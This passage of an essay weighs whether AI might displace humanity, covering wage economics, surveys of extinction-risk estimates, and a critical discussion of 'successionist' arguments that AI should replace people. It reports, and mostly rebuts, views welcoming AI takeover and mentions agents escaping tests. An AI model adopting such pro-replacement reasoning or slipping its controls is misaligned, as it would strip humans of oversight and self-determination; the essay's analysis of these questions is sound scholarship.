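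Countries that depend on oil give some idea of what might follow. A government funded by oil needs less from its citizens, and many such governments are repressive. But Norway has a great deal of oil and is one of the most democratic countries in the world. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil, and it put much of the money into a public fund. So citizens can keep their influence even when their government depends on them less, though it helps if their rights were secure beforehand.

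This argument needs fewer assumptions than Hendrycks's. It doesn't require selfish machines, and it holds whether we call the process evolution or breeding. Human choices drive every step. Boudry's objection that people control AI's reproduction has little force here, because the people in control are the ones under pressure to replace everyone else.

The main economic objection, based on the principle of comparative advantage, is that people would still have useful work even if machines were better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or do 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or do one repair. If the person does a repair, the machine has six more minutes for writing, which is enough for 10 reports. As long as machines are scarce, competition should therefore lead firms to employ the person to do repairs.

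The principle of comparative advantage is sound, but it doesn't determine how much a person will earn. If a machine costs $5 an hour to run and does a repair in six minutes, the repair costs 50 cents, so nobody has a reason to pay a person more than that for the same job, even if it takes the person an hour. As machines become cheaper, that limit falls, and it could easily fall below the cost of food. Comparative advantage protects wages best when machines are hard to make, and a robot economy that doubled every year would make them plentiful. Customers would still want people to do some work, such as performing music or looking after children. That work might be very well paid in a rich economy, but it would not necessarily give the workers any say over how the economy ran.

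A second version of the objection is that the profits machines make go to shareholders, who are people. If everyone owned a share of the machines, perhaps through their pensions or a public fund like Norway's, people could stop working and become much richer. Competition wouldn't prevent this, since a firm owned by pensioners can automate as fully as any other.

This is the best answer to the fear that people would end up poor, and it also suggests a remedy. But most people now own very little, and those who depend on wages would have to gain a share before their work lost its value and they lost their bargaining power. Ownership also lasts only as long as a state enforces it. Retired people living on dividends from companies run entirely by AI would be relying on a government that no longer needed them as workers, soldiers or taxpayers. They could still vote, but almost everything else they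 had would depend on the government continuing to count their votes.

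## How likely displacement is thought to be, and what people fear

Researchers have asked AI specialists when machines will match people at nearly everything, and how likely AI is to wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it. The second answer doesn't follow from the first, since someone can expect human-level machines within ten years and still expect people to keep control of them.

### When machines might match people

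The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people, about 15 per cent of those they reached, took part. Respondents forecast when unaided machines could do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

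AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The date for a 50 per cent chance had moved to 2042, from 2061 in the 2016 survey, so the expected wait had shrunk from 45 years to 18. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

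The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires a system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates are later than the AI Impacts date, which is odd because the panel's definition leaves out physical work.

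In October 2026 the website Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers using a lower bar for AGI, which it defined as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 per cent thought AGI already existed. The sample is small, but the result shows that a predicted date for AGI means little unless the term is defined.

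Some of the specialists' forecasts may be too cautious. In spring 2026 the panel's experts expected that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR put an early Claude Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes, 18 minutes short of that forecast with more than seven months of the year left. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents thought machines would need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals. OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts about three years later, though mathematicians have not yet judged how good they are.

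### Extinction or permanent disempowerment

AI Impacts also asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in December 2024, while the mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. The means are higher because a minority gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, 26 per cent of researchers put the chance at 25 per cent or more.

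The median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, but opinion changed much less than that suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump that far when a few of them change their minds. In the latest round, 51 per cent of respondents gave a figure of at least 10 per cent. If slightly fewer than half had done so, the median might well have stayed at 5 per cent.

This question doesn't quite measure the chance of displacement. It covers an engineered plague that killed everyone and left no successor, but might not cover a future in which people lived comfortably under machine rule, if the respondent didn't consider that severe. Katja Grace concedes in *FAQ*, her answers to critics of the survey, that it isn't clear how much of the probability people place on literal extinction.

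In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a more precisely defined disaster, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate answers for two futures: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

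| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | extinction or similar disempowerment | no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | extinction or similar disempowerment | no deadline | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people in five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people in five years | 2100 | 10% |
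| Expert panel, 2026 | AI event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |

Humanity could suffer the panel's 10 per cent disaster and still run the planet afterwards. It could also lose the planet without anyone dying.

Estimates vary far more than the medians suggest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked together on forecasts. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Individuals differ even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99 per cent, with LeCun, at effectively zero.

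### Why similar people give different answers

AI Impacts randomly assigns people to different versions of its questions, so the groups should hold much the same views on average, yet their answers differ a great deal. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the date for a 50 per cent chance that machines could take over every *task* was 2047, but for every *occupation* it was 2116. In the next round, the dates were 2042 and 2098. The gap seems puzzling because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. People asked about occupations may have given later dates because they had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and about which job would be the last to go. Some may also have imagined how long employers would take to adopt the machines, although they were told not to.

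The form of the answer also affects the forecast. Some respondents named the year by which they thought human-level machines had a 50 per cent chance of existing, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability for particular years, and their combined answers put the 50 per cent point 34 years away.

Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median 5 per cent chance that AI advances in general would cause human extinction or disempowerment. A similar group gave a median of 10 per cent when the question specified "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome and can't be more likely than all the ways together. The forecasters whom Tversky and Kahneman tested made the same kind of mistake about Poland, since naming a cause makes an outcome easier to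 imagine.

Giving people examples of low probabilities can change their estimates much more. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace discusses, some college graduates saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who simply gave a percentage. Grace doubts that this undermines her survey, because a researcher who meant one in a million and felt obliged to write a whole number would have written 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. Her reply is fair, but it leaves open which figure people would stand by if they saw both.

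Careless reporting can add to the confusion. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses a question that asked the Forecasting Research Institute's panel what share of panellists would describe progress as "rapid" in 2030. The institute reported the answers as if they were probabilities that progress would be rapid. But a forecaster who was certain progress would be slow might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, and so answer 20 per cent.

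### Who takes part

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read AI Impacts' questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). If many sceptics did the same, the results would exaggerate the profession's concern.

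With a response rate of 10 per cent, non-response bias could be large. Suppose 51 per cent of respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more, but only 30 per cent of non-respondents would have. The true share would then be about 32 per cent.

Grace has good evidence that the result isn't due to worried researchers being more likely to respond. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 per cent of people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because it asked about extinction. More importantly, people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5 per cent, and they are unlikely to have taken part to promote a cause. Non-respondents could still differ in other ways, but they would have to differ a lot for the typical answer to be close to zero.

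Surveys without such precautions can give far higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50 per cent when the audience at a Harvard event on the danger answered a similar question beforehand. The wording differed slightly, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are also not typical. Interviews published in 2026 by the campaigning research group Palisade call for the same caution, because Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and many of the interviewees work on safety. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent at least.

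### What the percentages measure

Even a perfectly sampled and worded survey would measure only what specialists believe. We trust a weather forecaster's "10 per cent" because we can check whether it rains on about a tenth of the days given that forecast. We can't check a 10 per cent estimate for human extinction this way, because there is only one humanity to observe.

Waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle much either. Suppose that in 2023 you thought the concerned group's figure (20 per cent) and the sceptics' figure (0.12 per cent) were equally likely to be right. If 2100 then arrived without a catastrophe, you should be only about 56 per cent confident that the sceptics had been right, because the concerned group had also given that outcome a high probability (80 per cent, compared with the sceptics' 99.88 per cent).

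*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to AI Impacts' question. The median estimate was 10 per cent, and nine tenths of the estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than among human experts. But the models learnt from much of the same text, which probably included reports of earlier surveys, so their answers are far from independent and their agreement is not proof of accuracy.

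The human surveys are still useful. As Grace points out, people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the surveys show that some do. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, and an informed guess is better than an unexamined one. But given all these problems, the difference between 5 and 10 per cent is far too small to base a policy on.

### What the public fears, with and without prompting

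SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports on an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. In the poll, 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 per cent that it would escape human control.

Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, days after the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Supporters of the two main parties gave similar answers. Together the three groups make up 63 per cent, but someone who sees a moderate risk needn't expect the disaster to happen, so the poll doesn't show that fear has grown since 2025.

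Concern about AI varies widely between countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, but only 16 per cent of South Koreans were. The median across the countries was 34 per cent. Pew's question covers everything from chatbots to unemployment, so the answers don't measure how many people in each country expect machines to take over.

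Answers about the end of humanity also fit poorly with answers about smaller disasters. In a 2026 Forecasting Research Institute survey, members of the public gave a median probability of 35 per cent to an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Human extinction caused by AI would count as such an event, so its probability by 2050 can't be higher. People who expect extinction may expect it after 2050, but more likely many people haven't compared the two ideas. Those who call extinction "somewhat likely" in a poll may be expressing unease more than making a forecast.

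More people worry about jobs. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The comparison with the 53 per cent in YouGov's poll is rough, because being concerned about something is different from thinking it likely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 specialists rated 24 risks in late 2025. Even assuming practical safeguards, they gave inequality and unemployment more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

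Few people mention human extinction unprompted. In summer 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3 per cent named existential risk, compared with 7 per cent who named jobs, 9 per cent misinformation and 11 per cent deliberate misuse. Another 4 per cent were worried about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, which overlaps with the fear of displacement. The survey had 4,260 usable responses, about 4 per cent of the people invited. In 2025, Pew asked members of the American public who rated the risks of AI as high to explain why, and the most common answer was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships.

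These results don't contradict AI Impacts' survey, because a researcher can think there is a 10 per cent chance of losing everything and still worry most about faked videos, which are already here. The same pattern appears in AI Impacts' latest round, where 83 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology, but their data only show which concerns come to mind first.

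### Robots and human distinctiveness

People can fear for their livelihood, safety, status or species. A translator may lose her job to a machine while humans remain dominant. IBM's Deep Blue endangered no one when it beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, but it took away a source of human pride. Psychologists have studied this threat to status by testing whether robots make people feel that humans are less special.

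In *Blurring Human–Machine Distinctions* (2016), Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten showed people pictures of three kinds of robot: mechanical ones, humanoids with a roughly human shape, and androids that look almost exactly like people. In both studies, participants thought androids would do the most damage to humans and human identity, and mechanical robots the least. In the second study, participants also felt that androids blurred the line between humans and robots the most, and this feeling statistically accounted for much of their concern. The researchers changed only the pictures, so they can't be sure that the blurred line caused the concern. Androids also strike many people as creepy, which could produce both the sense of a blurred line and the concern.

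In *Can We Control It?* (2017), Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck had participants learn about either autonomous robots that could disregard human commands or robots that could only obey. Those who learnt about the autonomous robots saw robots as a greater threat, both to human uniqueness and to jobs, safety and resources, and were more opposed to robotics research. The study groups jobs and safety together as "realistic" threats, so its results don't show which of them participants had in mind. Participants also weren't asked whether they expected robots to take humanity's place.

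Appearance alone may matter less than Ferrari's study suggests. In a 2016 experiment by Yogeeswaran and colleagues, people found an android more threatening than a humanoid if they had heard that such robots could outperform humans. People who had not heard this found the two equally threatening.

That is relevant to language models, which have great abilities but no body. In *The AI Effect* (2023), Santoro and Monin found that people who read about advances in AI placed more weight on traits they thought machines lacked when judging what is essential to being human. In four experiments with 1,708 people, published the same year, Millet and colleagues found that participants liked a picture less if they believed AI had made it. The bias was stronger among those who thought creativity was uniquely human. So people seem to defend their status partly by changing what they base it on. These studies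 don't measure fear of displacement, because people can change their view of what makes humans special without expecting to be displaced.

### Projection or dismissal?

The fear of displacement may be a projection of our own behavior. Humans have conquered other humans and most other animals, and our stories are full of robot uprisings, so we may assume that a clever machine would behave as we did. Differences between countries give this some support. South Korea has more industrial robots per worker than any other country, yet its people are among the least worried in Pew's survey, so concern depends on more than contact with machines.

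Projection explains AI researchers' views less well. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some of them how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent thought less likely than not, while 82 per cent thought it likely that at least some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. The researchers therefore seem more concerned that AI will be unpredictable than that it will seek power.

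Conversely, people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. In O'Donovan's survey, one researcher was not worried about a "SkyNet-like scenario", and another complained that people treat AI "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55 per cent of respondents thought that people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* finds that many AI experts know little about the basic ideas of AI safety, so some of them may be rejecting the scenario they know from films without knowing the serious arguments.

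Films don't seem to have made the idea unbelievable to the public, since most Americans tell pollsters that it is likely or at least a real risk. SmarterArticles wonders why they still carry on as usual. In the 2025 poll, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. That isn't good evidence of disbelief, because a person who gave up chatbots would lose something useful without noticeably changing humanity's chances. A pause in AI development would make more difference, and nearly half of the Americans in Politico's poll wanted one.

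Experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, published in 2025, come closest to testing whether people dismiss warnings about AI. They showed news headlines to 10,800 people across three studies. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger made people more concerned about catastrophe. Concern about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, didn't fall, and remained much stronger than concern about catastrophe.

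## Whether a machine successor would be a loss

Most people who estimate the chance of displacement assume that it would be a disaster. Successionists instead think humanity should accept or even welcome being replaced by AI, as Moravec and Lovelock did when they wrote cheerfully about the machines that would follow us.

The best-known successionist is probably Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as calling digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. When Elon Musk disagreed in 2015, Page accused him of speciesism, or prejudice in favour of one's own species. Sigal Samuel recounts this in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), which reports on a growing movement of people who agree with Page.

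### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trying things out. He gave the clearest short argument for expecting a successor to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview published in September 2025:

1. No government or organisation runs humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
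2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI or to "augmented humans" is inevitable, so even he doesn't claim that the successor must be wholly artificial.

Sutton's first step, that there is no world government, is meant to explain why nobody could call a halt. The step is true, but a halt might not need a world government. A few governments could do a great deal by controlling the supply of advanced chips, which depends on machines from a single Dutch company. The fourth step, that the most intelligent gain power, is doubtful among people, since the cleverest physicists rarely run countries. It is more convincing when the gap in intelligence is as wide as the one between humans and gorillas. Sutton describes all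 four steps as "clear and sure to happen", but if each had a 90 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four happening would be only about two in three.

Every step is a prediction, and people can accept a prediction without liking it. In Teslo (2026), *Handing over humanity*, an employee of a large AI company says that rule by a superintelligence is "not my preferred outcome", but sees no alternative and fears death more. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay giving its author's own views, describes a widespread but mostly unspoken expectation that competition will end human primacy. The author doesn't find this a positive vision.

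Sutton can welcome succession only if he also believes that a world run by AI would be at least as good as one run by people. He gives several reasons to think so. Understanding intelligence would complete a project that people have pursued for thousands of years and begin a fourth great stage of the universe, after dust, stars and life. People can already create intelligent beings by having children, but without understanding how they work, whereas he expects us to understand the minds we design. He also thinks the present situation is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change.

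The point about understanding doesn't fit current AI very well. Developers train their systems and then run experiments to find out what the systems have learnt. Sutton thinks today's language models are a dead end, so he may expect later systems to be easier to understand. But he wants those systems to learn from their own experience, so they would also learn things that no designer chose.

Patel accepts the four steps but questions Sutton's optimism. Russians in the 1900s had good reason to want change, he says, but they should have asked what kind of change before supporting a revolution. Sutton suggests we could choose to regard AIs as our offspring and take pride in them. Patel answers that kinship isn't enough, because the Nazis were human too and we wouldn't want to hand the future to them. He wants us to give AI good values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton asks whether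 there are any universal values to give it, though he agrees that any change should be voluntary.

Sutton has compared AI to children before, asking in a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* whether parents would want a button that turned their child off for doing the wrong thing. They wouldn't, but they do spend many years teaching the child how to behave, and the police can arrest the child later for hurting someone. Asked whether he would be at peace with AI wiping out humanity, Sutton replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". That view is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the question, because concern for human DNA is rarely why people object to being wiped out.

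### Faggella's condition and Shiller's argument

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants AI to replace us only if it is a "worthy successor", so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future of life. He thinks it would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers and kinds of experience. Shapiro (2026) explains in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that Faggella uses "potentia" to mean something like the spark of life, and that he thinks we have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

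At a symposium Faggella organised in New York in September 2025, Samuel said that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that humanity is a torch carrying its flame. He saw no reason to tie our moral hopes to human chromosomes if AI could carry the flame further and have forms of bliss that we can't imagine.

Anyone who accepts Faggella's torch metaphor has agreed, perhaps without noticing, that people matter only for the experiences they contain, as a torch matters only for the flame it carries. Most of us don't think about the people we love this way. A widower would still grieve for his wife if someone offered him a happier one.

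Derek Shiller gives a more careful argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017). He argues that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we can do it with a fairly small sacrifice. We may soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and mental traits we choose, so their lives could be much better than human lives. Because humans would use up limited resources that these creatures could use instead, Shiller concludes that we should arrange our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them.

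Shiller doesn't assume that succession is inevitable. His argument implies that governments shouldn't prevent it even if they easily could. The condition that the sacrifice be small also rules out a massacre. People could meet that condition with the least sacrifice by living out their lives and having no more children.

The argument relies heavily on the assumption that we could choose the creatures' traits, including how happy they are, but developers in 2026 couldn't reliably make an AI agent stay inside a test. The argument also depends on the assumption that the two populations must compete for the same resources. They would have much less need to compete if the machines could live elsewhere in the solar system.

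### How large is the movement?

Samuel reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York symposium, along with members of think tanks that influence American policy. She could quote only the keynote speakers by name. One researcher from a large AI company told her it would be fine if humans didn't survive, because AI had learnt from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. A biologist preferred to merge humans with AI, and expected only a select group to make it through the change.

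Samuel concludes that successionism is "not a fringe view". Her article shows that it has influential followers, but we can't judge how common they are from an invitation-only meeting on the subject. Some of her other evidence concerns effective accelerationism, a movement founded in 2022 that advocates developing AI as fast as possible. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Samuel points out that prominent investors have praised the movement, but someone can want faster AI for the sake of medicine or profit and still hope that people will survive to benefit from it.

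Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that it is painful to watch AI progress while recognising its risks, and that people look for ideas to relieve the tension. Successionism does this by presenting our replacement as desirable, heroic or unavoidable. This may well explain why some people who build AI find it attractive. Turing made the opposite suggestion, that people reject machine intelligence because they want to feel superior. Neither explanation shows that the people it describes are wrong.

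### Consent

One objection is that replacement would wrong living people, who haven't agreed to it. Killing them would be mass murder, whatever came afterwards. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accused Page and Sutton of "playing dice with humanity's future" when Jacobin asked him about their views (*Can Humanity Survive AI?*, 2024).

Successionists can reply that nobody has to die early. Couples are entitled not to have children, and a generation that freely chose to be the last would wrong no one, because people who are never born can't complain.

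This works only if nearly everyone makes the same choice. If 99 per cent of people decided to have no children but the remaining 80 million had three per couple, that group would grow by half each generation. It would reach eight billion after about eleven and a half generations, or a little over three hundred years. A completely voluntary extinction is therefore very unlikely. To end humanity, somebody would have to stop the last few million people from having children, and those people would have good reason to object.

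Many people would also object if humans survived but lost their dominance. Ruxandra Teslo thinks even the optimistic visions of a future with superintelligence leave little room for people to determine their own lives. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) describes an essay in which the writer Scott Alexander imagines a superintelligence of godlike wisdom and kindness. Alexander thinks we should ask it to arrange the universe as it sees fit. If it were that wise, it might leave most decisions to us because it would know how much we value making them, but we would then be making them with its permission.

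Sutton's wish for voluntary change is hard to reconcile with his prediction. If power will go to the most intelligent whatever anyone does, people who vote against succession will be displaced along with everyone else. He could say that we should at least make the change as voluntary as possible. That would give us a reason to slow down, because winning the agreement of eight billion people would take a long time.

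### Successors that feel nothing

If machines have no experiences, nothing can be good or bad for them, and a world with only such machines would have no welfare in it. This prospect horrified George Eliot's narrator.

Shiller and Faggella both accept the point, since Shiller argues for creatures with good lives and Faggella requires his successor to be conscious. Sutton is vaguer. He told Jacobin that the light of our understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". A few philosophers think knowledge or beauty has some value even if nobody experiences it, but it would be odd to give up every human pleasure for that value alone.

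Biological naturalists might be right about consciousness, and we have no accepted way of finding out. Suppose that artificial lives would be 1.5 times as good as human ones if the machines were conscious. Replacing humans with an equal number of machines would then increase expected welfare only if we were more than two-thirds sure that the machines were conscious. A successionist can answer that machines might be far more numerous. With a thousand times as many, any chance above 1 in 1,500 would be enough.

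I doubt many people would accept that bet, and they have good reason to refuse, because the most likely result would be a universe with no welfare at all and no way to undo the mistake. Even someone who accepts it should want to wait. If the successors might flourish for a billion years, studying consciousness for another thousand years would take up only a millionth of that time and could prevent the loss of all of it. So uncertainty about consciousness gives successionists a reason to oppose most of the AI that companies are building.

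### Is loyalty to humanity a prejudice?

Page's charge of speciesism comes from the debate about animals. Peter Singer and others argued that an animal's pain matters as much as equal human pain, so ignoring it because of the animal's species is like ignoring someone's pain because of their race. If a machine could suffer, the same argument would apply to it, and the fact that it was made of silicon would be a poor excuse for torturing it.

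We can take a machine's suffering seriously without agreeing to be replaced by it. In his essay "The Human Prejudice", the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines a similar case, in which wise and benevolent aliens arrive, study us fairly and conclude that the universe would be better without us. Williams thinks that humans are entitled to take the human side, and that a human who helped the aliens because their reasoning was sound would have misunderstood something about ethics.

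A successionist can reply that racists also talk about taking their own side. Williams answered that racists usually rely on false beliefs about the people they despise, whereas loyalty to humanity doesn't require any. A person can admit that the aliens are kinder and cleverer than we are and still resist them.

Loyalty has limits. A mother may buy her own child a bicycle even if another child needs it more, but she may not steal the other child's bicycle. Loyalty to humanity gives us a strong reason not to create our replacements, since nobody is harmed if they never exist. Loyalty would be a much weaker excuse for destroying conscious machines that already existed and had done nothing wrong. The charge of prejudice will therefore become more serious if people ever create such machines.

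In "Rescuing Conservatism", G. A. Cohen gives a reason for keeping humanity that doesn't depend on favouring our own species. He argues that we have a reason to preserve something valuable even when we could replace it with something somewhat better. For example, a museum shouldn't burn a good painting to make room for a slightly finer one. Successionists can accept this but reply that their successors would be vastly better, which might outweigh the reason to preserve humanity. They can also point out that humanity is always replacing itself, since everyone alive today will be dead in about 120 years. Humanity lasts as a chain of parents, children, languages and customs, and the dispute is partly about whether machines that learnt from us would belong to that chain.

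Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. This is a good reply to anyone who claims to speak for the universe, but it is less effective against Shiller, because his artificial creatures would be valuable to themselves too.

### The next step in evolution

Page and Sutton both describe succession as a stage in the development of the universe. Even if they are right, that gives us no reason to approve of it. Evolution produced the rabies virus as well as the human brain, so we need not make way for something just because evolution led to it. Later stages of the universe are not always better either, since the stars will eventually burn out and leave it dark.

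Wells's teacher T. H. Huxley argued in an 1893 lecture, "Evolution and Ethics", that the moral progress of society depends on "combating" the cosmic process rather than imitating it. Medicine, for example, works against natural selection by saving people who would otherwise have died.

Successionists can reply that they admire evolution's direction, from dust to creatures that can think and feel. That is a better argument, but it justifies the successor by appealing to thought and feeling rather than to evolution. Huxley's point also doesn't affect Shiller's argument, which never appeals to evolution.

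### Torres's wider charge

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that journalists like Samuel see only part of the problem. Many people in Silicon Valley reject successionism but still want posthumans, beings so altered that they no longer count as human, to replace our species. They want to become these posthumans themselves, perhaps by uploading their minds, whereas successionists are content with separate AIs. Torres regards this as a disagreement between two kinds of "pro-extinctionism", and names Sam Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples of the posthuman kind, which the term "successionism" doesn't cover.

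Torres distinguishes creating or becoming posthumans from letting them replace everyone else. People who want only the first hold what Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres thinks that view is hopeless in practice, because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources posthumans wanted.

The line between transformation and replacement is also less clear than it looks. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) argues that an uploaded mind wouldn't be you. Software can be copied, so one copy could be in France and another in China, and you can't be in both places. If that is right, someone who hopes to survive as software will be replaced by it. The philosopher Derek Parfit would have replied that identity isn't what matters, and that a being with your memories and character may give you everything you care about in survival. Even on his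 view, uploading doesn't help people who never get the chance to do it.

The people Torres criticises can answer that they want to give humans more choices. Altman has said that OpenAI's tools should elevate people, which fits that answer, although The Nation reports that he also told the New Yorker in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded. Nick Bostrom has long argued that enhancement should be voluntary, and that humans and posthumans could respect each other's dignity. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. In the passages Torres quotes, Amodei describes longer lives and greater intelligence, and warns that uploading carries risks. So the charge is based mainly on what Torres expects to happen, and the people Torres criticises may be wrong about the consequences of their plans without wanting those consequences.

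The prediction itself is also questionable. Gorillas are of little use to us and occupy land we could farm, yet people pay to protect them. Posthumans might do the same for us. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so beings who could collect the rest would give up very little by leaving us our share.

Yudkowsky has explained why this isn't much comfort. Being able to spare something easily doesn't make anyone willing to give it. A man with $170 billion could give you the same fraction of his wealth, about $77, but he doesn't. Yudkowsky was writing about a superintelligence that cares nothing for us, whereas posthumans descended from people might care a little. But our survival would depend on their goodwill indefinitely, and the gorillas' dependence on ours shows how unreliable that can be.

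Torres is right that "successionism" can mislead if readers think everyone outside the movement wants humanity to stay as it is. Classifying both groups' goals as extinction can also mislead, because *Homo sapiens* might end without anyone having been replaced if every family freely chose small genetic improvements for a hundred thousand years, much as our ancestors became us. Samuel observes that humans have never been a fixed category, and that farming changed the shape of our jaws.

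It can also be hard to tell which view someone holds. On 5 October 2026 Musk, who had argued with Page on humanity's behalf, posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Altman had used the same image in 2017 for a fate he wanted us to avoid. According to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), many people took Musk to mean that AI should replace us, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. But Musk didn't say in the post what would happen to humanity afterwards, and the bootloader image doesn't settle it.

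### How people judge extinction

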